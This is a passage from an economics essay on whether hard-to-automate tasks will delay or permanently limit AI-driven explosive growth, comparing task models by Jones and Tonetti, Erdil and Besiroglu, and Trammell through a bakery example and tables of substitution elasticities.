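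So the late surge happens only if the remaining tasks run out. If they only shrink by a steady proportion, there is no surge, however few remain.

### Which schedule is more likely

Part of the answer is in the objection that Erdil and Besiroglu set out to rebut, which is that the computing power needed to automate different tasks has a distribution that is wide, fat-tailed, or both. Erdil and Besiroglu do not explore how a wide distribution and a fat-tailed one lead to different automation schedules.

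Suppose the computing power needed to automate a task varies widely but has an upper limit, with a tenth of all tasks in each of ten orders of magnitude. If computing power grows at a steady rate, each tenfold increase makes another tenth of the tasks automatable, and the tenth increase completes the set. Their reply works under this equal-number schedule. If the distribution has a fat tail instead, each tenfold increase might make half of the remaining tasks automatable. People would then keep about one task in a thousand after ten increases and one in a million after twenty, and some tasks would always remain. Their reply fails under this equal-proportion schedule, though growth could still be fast. If computing power rose tenfold every four years, the pace needed to cross ten orders of magnitude in 40 years, growth at σ = 0.3 with unlimited machines would be about 25% a year, but it would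 start at that rate and not accelerate.

Nobody has measured the shape of this distribution near its top, which is the part that matters. There is some reason to expect an upper end for software, since one system that could learn any office job as a person does would automate many different tasks at once. Physical work seems more likely to have a long tail because each odd building or unusual patient poses a slightly different problem, though a sufficiently general robot might shorten that tail too.

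Both schedules assume that the list of tasks stays fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu count only tasks that people could do in 2020, which leaves out work invented later. Jones and Tonetti defend a fixed list with the example of a farmer, who has always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They treat each of these as a new procedure for an old task. They acknowledge that some work, such as repairing computers, had no earlier counterpart, and that a new essential task can even lower output when tasks are complements. If AI creates essential work that only people can do, the human fraction will fall more slowly than either schedule implies, and full automation may keep being delayed.

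Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where machines never automate the last task but the fraction of tasks left to people still shrinks towards zero. They built several examples and found that growth exploded in some and stayed finite in others. The formula may explain why the results differ. The fraction can shrink towards zero whether the automation rate stays at 2% or climbs to 20% and beyond, but if the rate climbs, growth can become explosive while a few people are still at work. This requires some force that keeps raising the automation rate, since a steady rate produces only steady growth.

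## What happens to growth when a slow-improving task is finally automated

Automating a task adds more growth the longer that task has held back the rest of production. If people do a task for decades and barely improve, its productivity falls far behind that of other tasks, so a machine that replaces them has more to add. The gain can come as a sudden jump in output or as a faster growth rate, depending on how good the machine is when firms first adopt it. How long the gain lasts depends on which task becomes the bottleneck next.

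### The years before automation

In the bakery, machines do the mixing and baking, counted here as one task, and the baker does the shaping. Each task starts with half of the costs, and σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If the bakery comes to do four times as much machine work for each unit of shaping, the machine task's share of costs becomes a quarter as large as shaping's. Machine work falls from one half of the costs to one fifth, and shaping rises to four fifths, although the baker works just as he did before.

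Suppose machine work grows by 20% a year and shaping by 1%. Machine work then takes eight years to gain its fourfold lead, while annual growth in total output falls from 10.5% to 4.8%. The table follows the same bakery for thirty years. Its last column shows how much output would rise if a machine raised shaping to the level of the other steps at that point.

| Years | Lead of machine work | Cost share of shaping | Growth of output | Rise if shaping caught up |
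|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 10.5% | none |
| 8 | 4-fold | 80% | 4.8% | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 5.6-fold | 85% | 3.9% | 3.3-fold |
| 20 | 31-fold | 97% | 1.6% | 16-fold |
| 30 | 176-fold | 99% | 1.1% | 89-fold |

After thirty years, growth is almost down to the baker's own 1%, and nearly all of the bakery's spending goes on shaping.

Some of that spending can go to higher pay, because scarce work earns high returns. Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Their job combines several complementary tasks, so software that reads scans cheaply can make the rest of their work more valuable.

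Higher pay also brings automation closer. A shaping machine that was too expensive when the baker earned $20 an hour may pay for itself when he earns $40, even if nobody has improved the machine. The last tasks are automated this way in Jones and Tonetti's full-automation scenario, where wages rise until capital is cheaper than labor for every task.

### What a longer wait adds

The longer shaping waits to be automated, the more output rises when it is. This is clearest when a loaf needs machine work and shaping in fixed proportion (σ = 0), because output can then grow only as fast as shaping, at 1% a year. After ten years, the machines could handle 5.6 times as many loaves as the baker can shape, and after twenty years, 31 times as many. If a new machine then brought shaping level with the other steps, output would rise by the same factor.

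Waiting does not make the bakery richer, though. If it had automated shaping at the outset, it would be producing 38 times its original output by year 20. The bakery that waits is producing only 1.2 times its original output by then, and its customers have had much less bread in the meantime. The 31-fold rise then takes it to the same 38, so its growth is faster at the end because it starts from a lower output.

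How fast output grows also depends on how long shaping takes to catch up. If catching up takes five years and the other machines keep improving by 20% a year, output grows by 69% a year after a ten-year wait and by 139% a year after a twenty-year wait. If catching up takes twenty years, output grows by 31% a year after a ten-year wait and by 43% a year after a twenty-year wait. In all four cases, growth settles at 20% a year once shaping has caught up.

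A bakery that could sell its idle ovens and hire more bakers would lose less during the wait than the bakery in the example. It would therefore gain less afterwards, about 3.3-fold after ten years and 16-fold after twenty.

### A jump in output or faster growth

All these figures assume that the new machine catches up with the older ones, but firms usually have a reason to adopt a machine long before it does. Say the baker earns $30 an hour and shapes 60 loaves in that time, at a cost of 50 cents a loaf. A machine that rents for $10 an hour and shapes 20 loaves also costs 50 cents a loaf. The bakery may as well switch, but at first it gets no more bread for its money.

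Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for a whole economy. In their growth equation, the effect of switching is proportional to a difference in cost: what the newly automated tasks cost with workers, minus what they cost with machines. If machines improve smoothly, firms switch at the moment these costs are equal, and the effect is zero. Productivity growth is then

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_0 + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

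Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The tasks that machines do account for a share $s_K$ of total costs. Machines improve at their tasks at rate $g_k$, and people improve at theirs at rate $g_\ell$. The base rate $g_0$ is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved no faster than people.

Automating a task raises growth after the switch because the task then improves faster, and the effect is proportional to the task's share of costs. If a machine makes a task improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster, matching the computer industry's lead, it adds 7.6 points to growth when the task accounts for 80% of costs and 1.9 points when it accounts for 20%. Delay matters even without a jump at the switch, because the task's share of costs rises before the faster improvement begins.

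But the waiting example now looks less dramatic. A shaping machine that starts level with the baker and improves by 20% a year, like the bakery's other machines, raises growth from 1% to 20% but never narrows the 31-fold gap. Growth goes above 20% only if the new machine improves faster than the old ones. AI might well do so on software tasks. If the price of a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, as it recently has, a machine that starts level with the worker would close a 31-fold gap in under two years. A robot that improves as slowly as most industrial equipment would never close it.

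Output jumps only if the machine is already far cheaper than the worker when it takes over the task. Suppose it shapes loaves at a tenth of the baker's cost. If shaping makes up 80% of the cost of bread, bread becomes 72% cheaper, and the same money buys 3.6 times as much. If shaping makes up 20%, the same money buys 22% more. In both cases output rises once, and growth does not stay higher unless the machine keeps improving.

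There are several reasons why a machine may already be cheap by the time it takes over a task. A licensing rule can keep it out for years while its price falls, so the full saving comes all at once when the rule is lifted. Some tasks may also be hard to hand over one at a time. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell gave an example he got from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. She had to write him an email about the limits of task models and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its contents before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. A standard task model would count half of this work as automated and predict that her output doubles, when nothing changes. If a later system can do both the email and the call, it takes over both at once, although AI could have written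 the email years earlier.

Trammell concludes that the effects of automation could come later and more suddenly than task models predict. He also thinks they could be larger, because a single system could apply what it learns from one task to far more tasks than one person can do. This is a plausible correction to models that treat every task separately, but it rests on an anecdote, and nobody has measured how common such linked tasks are.

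Even where individual firms have a sudden jump, the rise across the whole economy may be gradual, because firms and regions adopt machines at different times. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

### Why the boost fades

Once the task is automated, its share of costs, which had been rising, starts to fall. Suppose the task starts with 80% of costs and its output now grows 9.5 points a year faster than everything else. At σ = 0.5, its share falls to one half after about 15 years and to one fifth after about 29, by which time the boost to growth has shrunk from 7.6 points to 1.9. At σ = 0.3, its share reaches those levels after only about 6 and 12.5 years. A lower σ means tasks are harder to substitute for one another, so the bottleneck slows growth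 more while it lasts, but the boost from removing it also fades sooner.

The total gain has a limit too. The formula for unlimited productivity implies that, if other tasks stay as they are, automating a task that accounts for 80% of costs can raise output at most fivefold at σ = 0.5 and about twofold at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5, the limit would have been twofold if the task had been automated when it accounted for half of costs.

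Computers show this pattern in the national accounts. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. They see this as what a σ below 1 would produce. The rise in the late 1990s also fits if firms were giving computers new work faster than prices fell. But this evidence comes from one industry and does not show how low σ is.

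Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much growth the fading would have removed if no new tasks had been automated. In their counterfactual, US businesses automate nothing after 1950, while the machines they already have improve at the historical rate. By 2023, machines' share of income falls to almost zero, compared with an actual 42%, and the economy loses at least 87% of its productivity growth. Switching a task to machines adds nothing on the day it happens, but without a steady supply of these switches most growth would have disappeared. Jones and Tonetti compare this with new firms such as Apple and Google, which added very little in their first year and an enormous amount since, so the measured contribution of new firms depends on how many years are included.

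The 87% depends heavily on how fast machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate was half as high, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation would give almost no boost that could later fade. That would weaken their account of past growth, but the boost from a machine that does improve quickly would still fade in the same way.

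### The next bottleneck

A boost can also end abruptly because another task becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the bakery has a third step, delivery, which has improved by 5% a year, and needs all its steps in fixed proportion. After twenty years, the machines can make 38 times the original output and the vans can deliver 2.7 times, but the baker can shape only 1.2 times. A perfect shaping machine would therefore raise output 2.2-fold, instead of the 31-fold possible if delivery were not a limit, and output would then grow at 5% a year, as fast as delivery improves. The gap between the slowest task and the next-slowest limits the rise, however far ahead the fastest tasks are.

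Bayesian Investor expects growth still to face bottlenecks after 2030, but thinks most will be inputs like energy rather than human labour. He argues that σ will then stop mattering. That goes too far, because a slow-growing input limits output in the same way whether it is electricity or nursing, and σ still determines how tightly. His underlying point is still important, because investment can multiply power stations but not nurses, so an energy bottleneck should ease faster than a labour bottleneck, at least until fuel, land or sites run short.

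AI research itself may go through the same sequence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that could hold back AI systems that improve AI. Human labour is one, if AI agents can do only parts of the research. Others are computing power for experiments and training, and a shortage of good data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. When its model allows for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale, the estimated elasticity of substitution is close to zero. If that is right, automating the researchers would move the bottleneck to computing power. The estimate is fragile, and the paper emphasises that its conclusion depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

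Human work can also remain the bottleneck even as machines take over more of it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this Baumol effect slows research if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

Trammell argues that overlooking a bottleneck can make a model predict too little growth. Research teams have always lost time because people exchange ideas slowly and each understands only part of a project. Writing and the internet have eased this over the centuries, and very large AI systems that hold a whole project in one memory could ease it much faster. A model that leaves out this bottleneck could miss the growth that comes from easing it. He thinks the standard models could be wrong in either direction, which seems right, since the bottleneck was already slowing growth before anyone modelled it.

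### Weaker incentives, less investment and too few machines

The waiting example also assumes that machine work keeps improving by 20% a year while the baker limits production. There are three reasons to doubt this.

Better ovens save the bakery less and less as ovens become a small part of its costs, so their makers have less reason to develop them. Inventors would do better to work on shaping the dough. Coey criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks, when in practice there would be intense incentives to direct innovation at the bottleneck. Firms should have a similar incentive when deciding where to put their machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that become more productive with data, and finds that when tasks are complements, firms direct capital towards the tasks with the least data. Automation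 then keeps spreading to new tasks.

Less research on ovens makes the gap open more slowly, which leaves less to gain when a shaping machine arrives. But more research on shaping should bring that machine sooner. The wait would be shorter and the later spurt of growth smaller than in the example. Research on cheap tasks would not necessarily stop, because inventors care about the amount of money they can earn, which need not fall when a task's share of output does. If output grows 2% a year, 3.0% of it after 25 years is still slightly more money than 4.3% was at the start.

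Slow output growth also leaves less to invest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment and research each take a fixed share of output, so a bottleneck that limits output also limits both. After twenty years of waiting, the bakery's output has risen by 22%, and so has its machine budget. To expand machine work 38-fold on that budget, its price must fall 31-fold. Computing has become cheaper at that pace, but ovens have not. For most physical equipment, a long wait would therefore leave a much smaller gap than the example suggests. Once the bottleneck eases, higher output pays for more machines and more research.

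Finally, someone has to build the new machines. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output and investment of 20% of output a year. One year's investment then equals 8% of the existing stock, and 5 of those 8 points only replace what wears out. If a newly automated task needed equipment worth a tenth of the existing stock, it would absorb all the remaining investment for more than three years. (GATE, the model that links AI investment to growth, includes adjustment costs for investing quickly, which stretch this out further.)

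If firms instead move existing machines to the new task, they have fewer left for the others. In Aghion and colleagues' model, one unit of capital can replace one unit of labour, and automating another task raises output only if there is more capital on each machine task than labour on each human task. If machines are scarcer than workers in this sense, spreading them more thinly lowers output. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, also warns that automation can spread capital thin and create bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti see a sign of this in US data. Between 1950 and 2023, the productivity term attached to capital fell by 1% a year even though machines were improving, as one would expect if each machine had to cover more tasks.

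These delays should matter less for AI software than for robots, because a firm with enough chips can run copies of a program as soon as it works.

### Growth that GDP can miss

If machines removed the last bottleneck and output of everything people buy today began to grow explosively, official statistics might show much less growth than one would expect. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP, which adjusts the value of output for inflation, might not reflect even an enormous acceleration in technology.

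Each good's growth counts towards GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending, as in the bakery. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and their number eventually grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a rising share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without music, and the music as well, but the economy appears to have slowed. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall below its level in a world that had never had music, although people in both worlds would eat the same amount.

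This is the Baumol effect again, but here it comes from what people want to buy. The problem would not arise if everyone had the same tastes and split their budget the same way at every income, but people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer. Trammell considers this a deeper problem than GDP's omission of free software and housework, which better measurement could fix in principle.

The market for books shows how the effect could continue after full automation. Anyone can now open unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, so output of that one good has already exploded. This adds nothing to GDP growth today, because readers spend their money on new books. In Trammell's model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, and measured growth stays constant throughout.

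The distortion could be large. Suppose output of all existing goods grows by 50% a year but these goods make up only a tenth of spending, while output of new goods, which make up the rest, grows by 2%. GDP then grows by 6.8% a year. That is far below the usual threshold for explosive growth, even though output of existing goods increases almost 58-fold in ten years.

Slow GDP growth after automation could mean that some essential input is still scarce, or that people have so much of the old goods that they now mostly buy new kinds. Telling these apart would require measuring quantities directly, such as the number of robots or the amount of energy in use. Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption to see how fast an economy is using up resources, and doubts that any single index can answer every question.

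His argument shows only that GDP can mislead in this way. He tentatively guesses that the same mechanism helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He told Epoch AI that it would be pretty weird if the effect held growth near today's rate indefinitely. When asked how quickly goods rise and fall as a share of spending, he had no figures.

He also thinks measured growth could become extremely fast. If robots can build robots, the limit is how fast they can multiply, and he notes that octopuses can in principle multiply 250,000-fold in a year. The middle half of his estimates for peak GDP growth in a fully automated world runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply holds GDP back before growth reaches ten times today's rate. Together, these estimates give roughly even odds that growth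 never exceeds that level, which is about where explosive growth begins. Part of that doubt is about what GDP measures rather than what machines will be able to do.

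## When a delay becomes a permanent limit

Hard-to-automate work delays fast growth if machines eventually take over every essential task, but prevents it permanently if people always have to do at least one. Economists can describe both outcomes precisely, but their models don't predict which will happen. An essential task might stay with people because machines can't do it, the law forbids them to, firms need people to supervise the machines, or customers insist on a person.

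### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases, which differ in how well machines can do the hardest tasks. If machines can do even the hardest task to some extent, wages eventually rise far enough to make machines worth using for it. After some finite date, people do no essential work, and growth explodes. If machines can't do some fixed fraction of tasks at all, say 5%, those tasks eventually limit growth, which falls to the rate at which people get better at them. In the borderline case, machines are useless only at the single hardest task. The fraction of tasks people do then keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth may or may not explode.

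Their simulations, with σ at 0.3, end up as follows:

| Tasks left to people | Long-run growth per person | Share of income going to owners of machines |
|---|---|---|
| None after a finite date | Explosive | 100% |
| A fixed 3% | 0.5% a year | 0% |
| Ever fewer, but never none | 19% a year, or explosive | About 36% |

When people keep 3% of the tasks, workers eventually earn all the income, because machine work becomes so abundant that it costs almost nothing.

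Jones and Tonetti chose the figure of 0.5% by introspection, though their historical estimates also suggest that people improve slowly. They think that, without computers, today's college graduates would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than the graduates of 1950, except perhaps because of better nutrition.

Jones and Tonetti get two results for the borderline case because they run the model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the pace they estimate for US business as a whole, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth explodes. The difference comes from how strongly automation and invention reinforce each other. By the model's equations, 19% growth requires machines to take over about 11% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7%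 a year since 1950.

At the slower speed, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth statistics for the rest of this century whether 3% of tasks will always need people. At the faster speed, we would find out sooner, because income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The model can't settle the matter either, because the answer is one of its assumptions. It treats a machine's productivity at a task as general progress multiplied by a fixed number for that task. If the number is zero, no amount of progress helps. But inventors sometimes build a machine that can do something no earlier machine could, so a task that is impossible for today's machines may not stay impossible. Jones and Tonetti say that historical data aren't necessarily a guide to the long run, and they include all three cases to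 remain agnostic.

### Automation that never finishes

Aghion and colleagues had already studied a version of the borderline case, in which machines take over a constant proportion of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is steady, and the owners' share of income rises from zero to about a third. Workers keep the other two thirds, even though the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. The same schedule made growth fade away in the earlier example, where the stock of inputs was fixed. Here growth continues because the economy invests part of its output in more machines every year, although the machines don't get better.

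This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. The constant proportion is also an assumption. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about how research leads to automation to derive a schedule for it.

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote that paper, and Xiaojie Liu also let machines improve in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). As Jones and Tonetti describe it, growth can then be steady even when automation is far from complete, because automation and better machines can have offsetting effects on the owners' share of income. Jones and Liu also make automation itself a result of innovation, and their steady path does not require the human fraction to be close to zero.

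New tasks for people could also keep growth steady. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Aghion and colleagues summarise, researchers can automate old tasks or discover new ones. If they do both equally fast, the fraction of tasks left to people stays constant, and so does growth. Every task could eventually be automated, as long as people always have enough new ones to do.

Endless automation can therefore accompany ordinary growth, growth of 19% a year or an explosion. The outcome depends on whether machines take over a rising proportion of the remaining tasks each year, and that depends partly on where firms put their resources. In the *Data-Driven Automation* model, firms direct capital towards the tasks with the least data, which is a reason to expect them to keep working on automating the hardest tasks. If the remaining tasks are merely hard to learn, this makes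 it less likely that a fixed fraction will always need people. It doesn't help with tasks that the law or customers reserve for people, because more data would not change the law or customers' preferences.

### An explosive burst before a permanent slowdown

Even if long-run growth is permanently limited, growth could be explosive before the limit takes hold. If people always keep 5% of tasks and σ is 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for freely moving inputs allows output to rise 400-fold. Spread over twenty years, that is 35% growth a year. If people keep 25% and σ is 1/3, output can rise eightfold, or 11% a year over the same period. The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The growth rates are not forecasts by Erdil and Besiroglu.

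| Tasks left | σ | Rise in output | Yearly growth over 20 years | Years that growth could average 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 400-fold | 35% | 23 |
| 5% | 1/3 | 89-fold | 25% | 17 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100-fold | 26% | 18 |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 19% | 13 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16-fold | 15% | 11 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 11% | 8 |

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the eightfold rise as roughly tenfold and say it would produce explosive growth if it took less than a decade. This is slightly too generous, because eightfold growth over ten years averages 23% a year, and averaging 30% would mean finishing in under eight years. But their definition requires only one year of growth above 30%, which an uneven rise over a decade could easily include.

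The bigger problem is that much of this rise has already happened. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still do 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 5%, output would rise about 25-fold at σ = 0.5 and 8.5-fold at σ = 0.3, again assuming unlimited machines and workers who move freely. Over twenty years, growth would average 17% or 11% a year, respectively. An explosive burst starting now would probably have to end within about a decade.

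The burst would be smaller still if workers couldn't move to the remaining tasks. The eightfold rise in the bottom row would then be only twofold, or 3.5% a year over twenty years. The size of the burst depends on σ and the fraction of tasks left, but whether it is explosive depends as much on its speed as on its size.

Growth afterwards would be very slow, but people would still be much richer. Suppose one economy grows 25-fold in twenty years and then grows 0.5% a year forever, while another grows 2% a year throughout. The second economy would need about 210 years to catch up.

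### Tasks that machines cannot do

The best technical case for a permanent limit rests on work that combines physical skill with judgement about people. Jones and Tonetti also include running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal in their list of such work. But they claim only that people seem likely to keep these tasks for several decades, which falls well short of a permanent limit.

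A task stays human for good only if machines can't do it at any price, because wages can rise enough to make even a very expensive machine worth using. Suppose a robot can look after a patient with dementia through the night, but at 50 times the cost of a nurse. If nurses' wages rise 2% a year faster than the cost of the robot, the robot becomes worth using after 198 years, or after 41 years if the gap is 10%. For anyone alive today, though, a delay of two centuries would differ little in practice from a permanent limit.

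It is hard to name a task that machines could never do at any price. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the human brain sets an upper limit on the energy and data that human-level performance requires in principle. Their argument counts against a permanent technical barrier, but it doesn't establish when engineers will match the brain's efficiency.

Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. He thinks their software is good enough to learn most jobs with more computing power and data, and that the main remaining constraint is ordinary hardware engineering. He concedes that some care work or sport might stay human, but not the tasks needed to expand "Elon Musk's empire". He may be right about building rockets and power stations, but world output also includes the care of dementia patients. If people spend a rising share of their income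 on such care, it will limit measured growth even while factories multiply.

Benjamin Jones raises a different technical objection in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. Even if machines could do every task, he argues, adding more of them might not produce much more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and the traffic might slow everyone down. To raise productivity in transport a thousandfold, someone has to invent a much faster way to travel. Research has similar limits, because theories have to be tested with experiments. If an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its theory, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

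This weakens the claim that full automation is enough for explosive growth. The simple model in which output is proportional to machines assumes that machines can multiply every kind of output. Rising wages don't help here, because the missing input is an invention or an experiment. AI might make the invention, as Jones accepts in principle, but then the case for explosive growth depends more on faster research than on automated production.

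### Tasks that the law reserves for people

Laws could bar machines from work they do well. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three kinds of rule: restrictions on very large training runs, limits on the use of copyrighted or other protected data, and bans on using AI without adequate human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. The restrictions on training and data would mainly slow AI down everywhere. Only the bans would reserve tasks for humans no matter how good the machines become.

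Rules that limit automation may last partly for political reasons. Benjamin Jones expects resistance to replacement from the owners of existing equipment and from workers, such as pilots, whose skills would lose their value. He also points out that most people live in countries where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest ones, and sometimes 100 times lower, although the technology to do better already exists. Bad governance can evidently keep a country from very large gains for a long time.

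This evidence counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply, that the gains from AI would be too large for governments to give up. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, where countries have strong reasons to get round any agreement, and they expect controls to be imperfect. They also mention England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving. People smuggled both out, and the government repealed the rules as futile. That episode shows how hard it is to stop technology from spreading abroad, but a rule that only a human judge may pass sentence is much easier to enforce, because the state runs the courts.

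Their argument is stronger for the world as a whole than for any one country. Suppose that a country with a tenth of world output allows full automation and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 2%. World growth passes 30% after about seven years, because the fast-growing country by then makes up most of the world economy. To prevent this, every sizeable country would have to keep similar rules in place for as long as the limit is to last. Falling training costs make that harder. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms double the efficiency of training in computer vision every 9 to 16 months. A restriction on large training runs would eventually have to cover small ones too.

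If the law allows only people to do a task, the price of that task rises as the rest of the economy grows. Customers then have more reason to demand a change in the law, but the workers it protects earn higher wages, which give them more reason to defend it and more money to do so.

Firms may be able to satisfy such a law while automating nearly all of the work. In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggests that AI could do the job while a qualified person gives legal approval. If a doctor needs one minute to approve a diagnosis that used to take half an hour, she can handle thirty times as many patients, so the human task limits output much less. But if the law requires her to check the evidence as thoroughly as before, she can handle few more patients.

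### Tasks that need human oversight

Firms might keep people in charge even if no law requires it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility that AI systems remain hard to align, meaning that developers can't reliably make them do what people intend. If a system invents references, for example, someone has to check its facts wherever accuracy matters. If people also worry about AI systems acting too independently, they may design the systems to leave important decisions to humans. Human decision-making could then limit output across the economy.

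They accept that oversight could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to people and σ were about 1/3. They consider both values unfavourable, but admit that alignment problems make the 25% figure less implausible.

Oversight could last longer than a legal ban because firms would have their own reasons to keep it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if unreliable AI costs its users more than it earns them, each firm has an interest in slowing down, even without an international agreement. No country would then gain by being the first to drop an oversight requirement.

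The usual reply, that rising wages give firms a reason to use fewer workers, is weaker for supervisors than for ordinary workers. As output per supervisor grows, so does the damage that one unnoticed mistake can do. If a supervisor's wage and the losses she prevents rise at the same rate, she remains just as worth employing. More reliable AI, or AI that can reliably check other AI, would change this. Either would be extremely valuable, so firms have a strong reason to work on them, and the need for human oversight would be permanent only if all those efforts failed.

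### Customers who want a person

The best candidates for permanently human work may be jobs where the person is part of what the customer buys, because better machines can't provide that. Chess programs beat every human player, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu mention therapists and teachers as other possible examples, and Chad Jones suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people.

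Rising wages will not necessarily drive these customers away. Suppose σ is 1/3 and the price of lessons with a human teacher doubles relative to everything else. Relative to other goods, people then buy about a fifth fewer lessons but spend almost 60% more on them. The share of income that goes to human teachers rises, as the Baumol effect predicts. If the price rises high enough, some people may try a machine teacher and find that they like it, but that would be a change in tastes, which the model does not guarantee.

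Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such preferences would have to cover a large part of the economy to prevent explosive growth. They think people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of current tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between goods (σ) is about 0.7. By their formula, output could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude. Both numbers are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to σ. If people insist on a human for 10% of tasks, output rises about 2,000-fold at σ = 0.7 but only 32-fold at σ = 1/3.

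They also point out that people have long accepted automation, so a similar argument would have predicted past growth badly. This is a fair point about most goods, since few buyers care whether a person or a machine wove their shirt. It is weaker evidence about care or performance, where customers have more reason to mind if a machine does the work.

A more convincing reply is that customers rarely need a person to do the whole job. A concert requires a human pianist, but machines could build the hall, make the piano and drive the audience home. So the fraction of work that stays human because customers prefer it that way could be well below the share of spending that goes to human services today.

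Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things, with no preference for human workers. Even if human tastes held back measured output, the production of energy, computer chips or weapons could still grow explosively.

### How likely a permanent limit is

Benjamin Jones considers growth of 30% a year by 2100 very unlikely, though he declines to give a probability. He says that pace would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (the exact figure is closer to 700). Average income in the United States today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so the economy would have to repeat all of history's gains ten times over. This comparison counts gains in absolute terms, which makes it sound more extreme than it is. A 100-fold rise takes between six and seven doublings, and a 1,000-fold rise takes about ten, or about 50% more.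 Ten doublings in 25 years would still be far outside all experience.

Davidson replies that much of the rise could come from giving everyone what rich people already have. In his example, average income rises from $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some people now spend. World output would then rise 100-fold, and if this took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. But rich people spend part of their money on other people's time and on land in good locations, and machines can't make more of either. His example therefore works better if machines can do everything than if some tasks still need people.

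Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate in words how likely each is to block explosive growth. They think it "unlikely" that regulation, slow automation, alignment problems, errors in measuring GDP, or shortages of inputs such as land and energy would do so. They rate the other four "very unlikely": customers' preference for people, unexpectedly difficult research, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

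Limits on land and energy could stop growth even if no task needed people any more. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of that risk shows roughly what they mean by "unlikely". They first calculate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before the growth rate rises tenfold, based on how rarely new bottlenecks have appeared as growth sped up in the past. They then settle on a substantially lower probability because there is room to expand. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If land limited output to 100 times its present level, growth could average 30% a year for about 18 years before reaching that limit.

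Several objections can add up to a serious doubt even if each is unlikely to block explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu call five objections unlikely. If each had, for illustration, an independent 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one did so would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the objections are not independent, since several depend on a low σ and very capable AI would help to overcome many of them at once, so the combined chance is lower than this calculation implies. Given AI that can do most or all tasks, they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, and call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

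Benjamin Jones mostly disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu about that condition. He thinks bottlenecks will prevail if AI can't do everything, and he doubts it ever will. Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can replace people at most or all tasks and ask what else could prevent explosive growth. Their even odds apply only if AI reaches that point, so someone who shares Jones's doubts could accept those odds and still think explosive growth improbable.

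## What data show about substitution and the pace of automation

How much hard-to-automate work slows growth depends mainly on σ and on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Economists can't observe either directly, so they infer σ from how firms respond to changes in wages and machine prices. Jones and Tonetti built their record of past automation by asking a language model.

### Estimates of substitution

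No statistical agency records prices and quantities for each task in an economy, so economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour instead.

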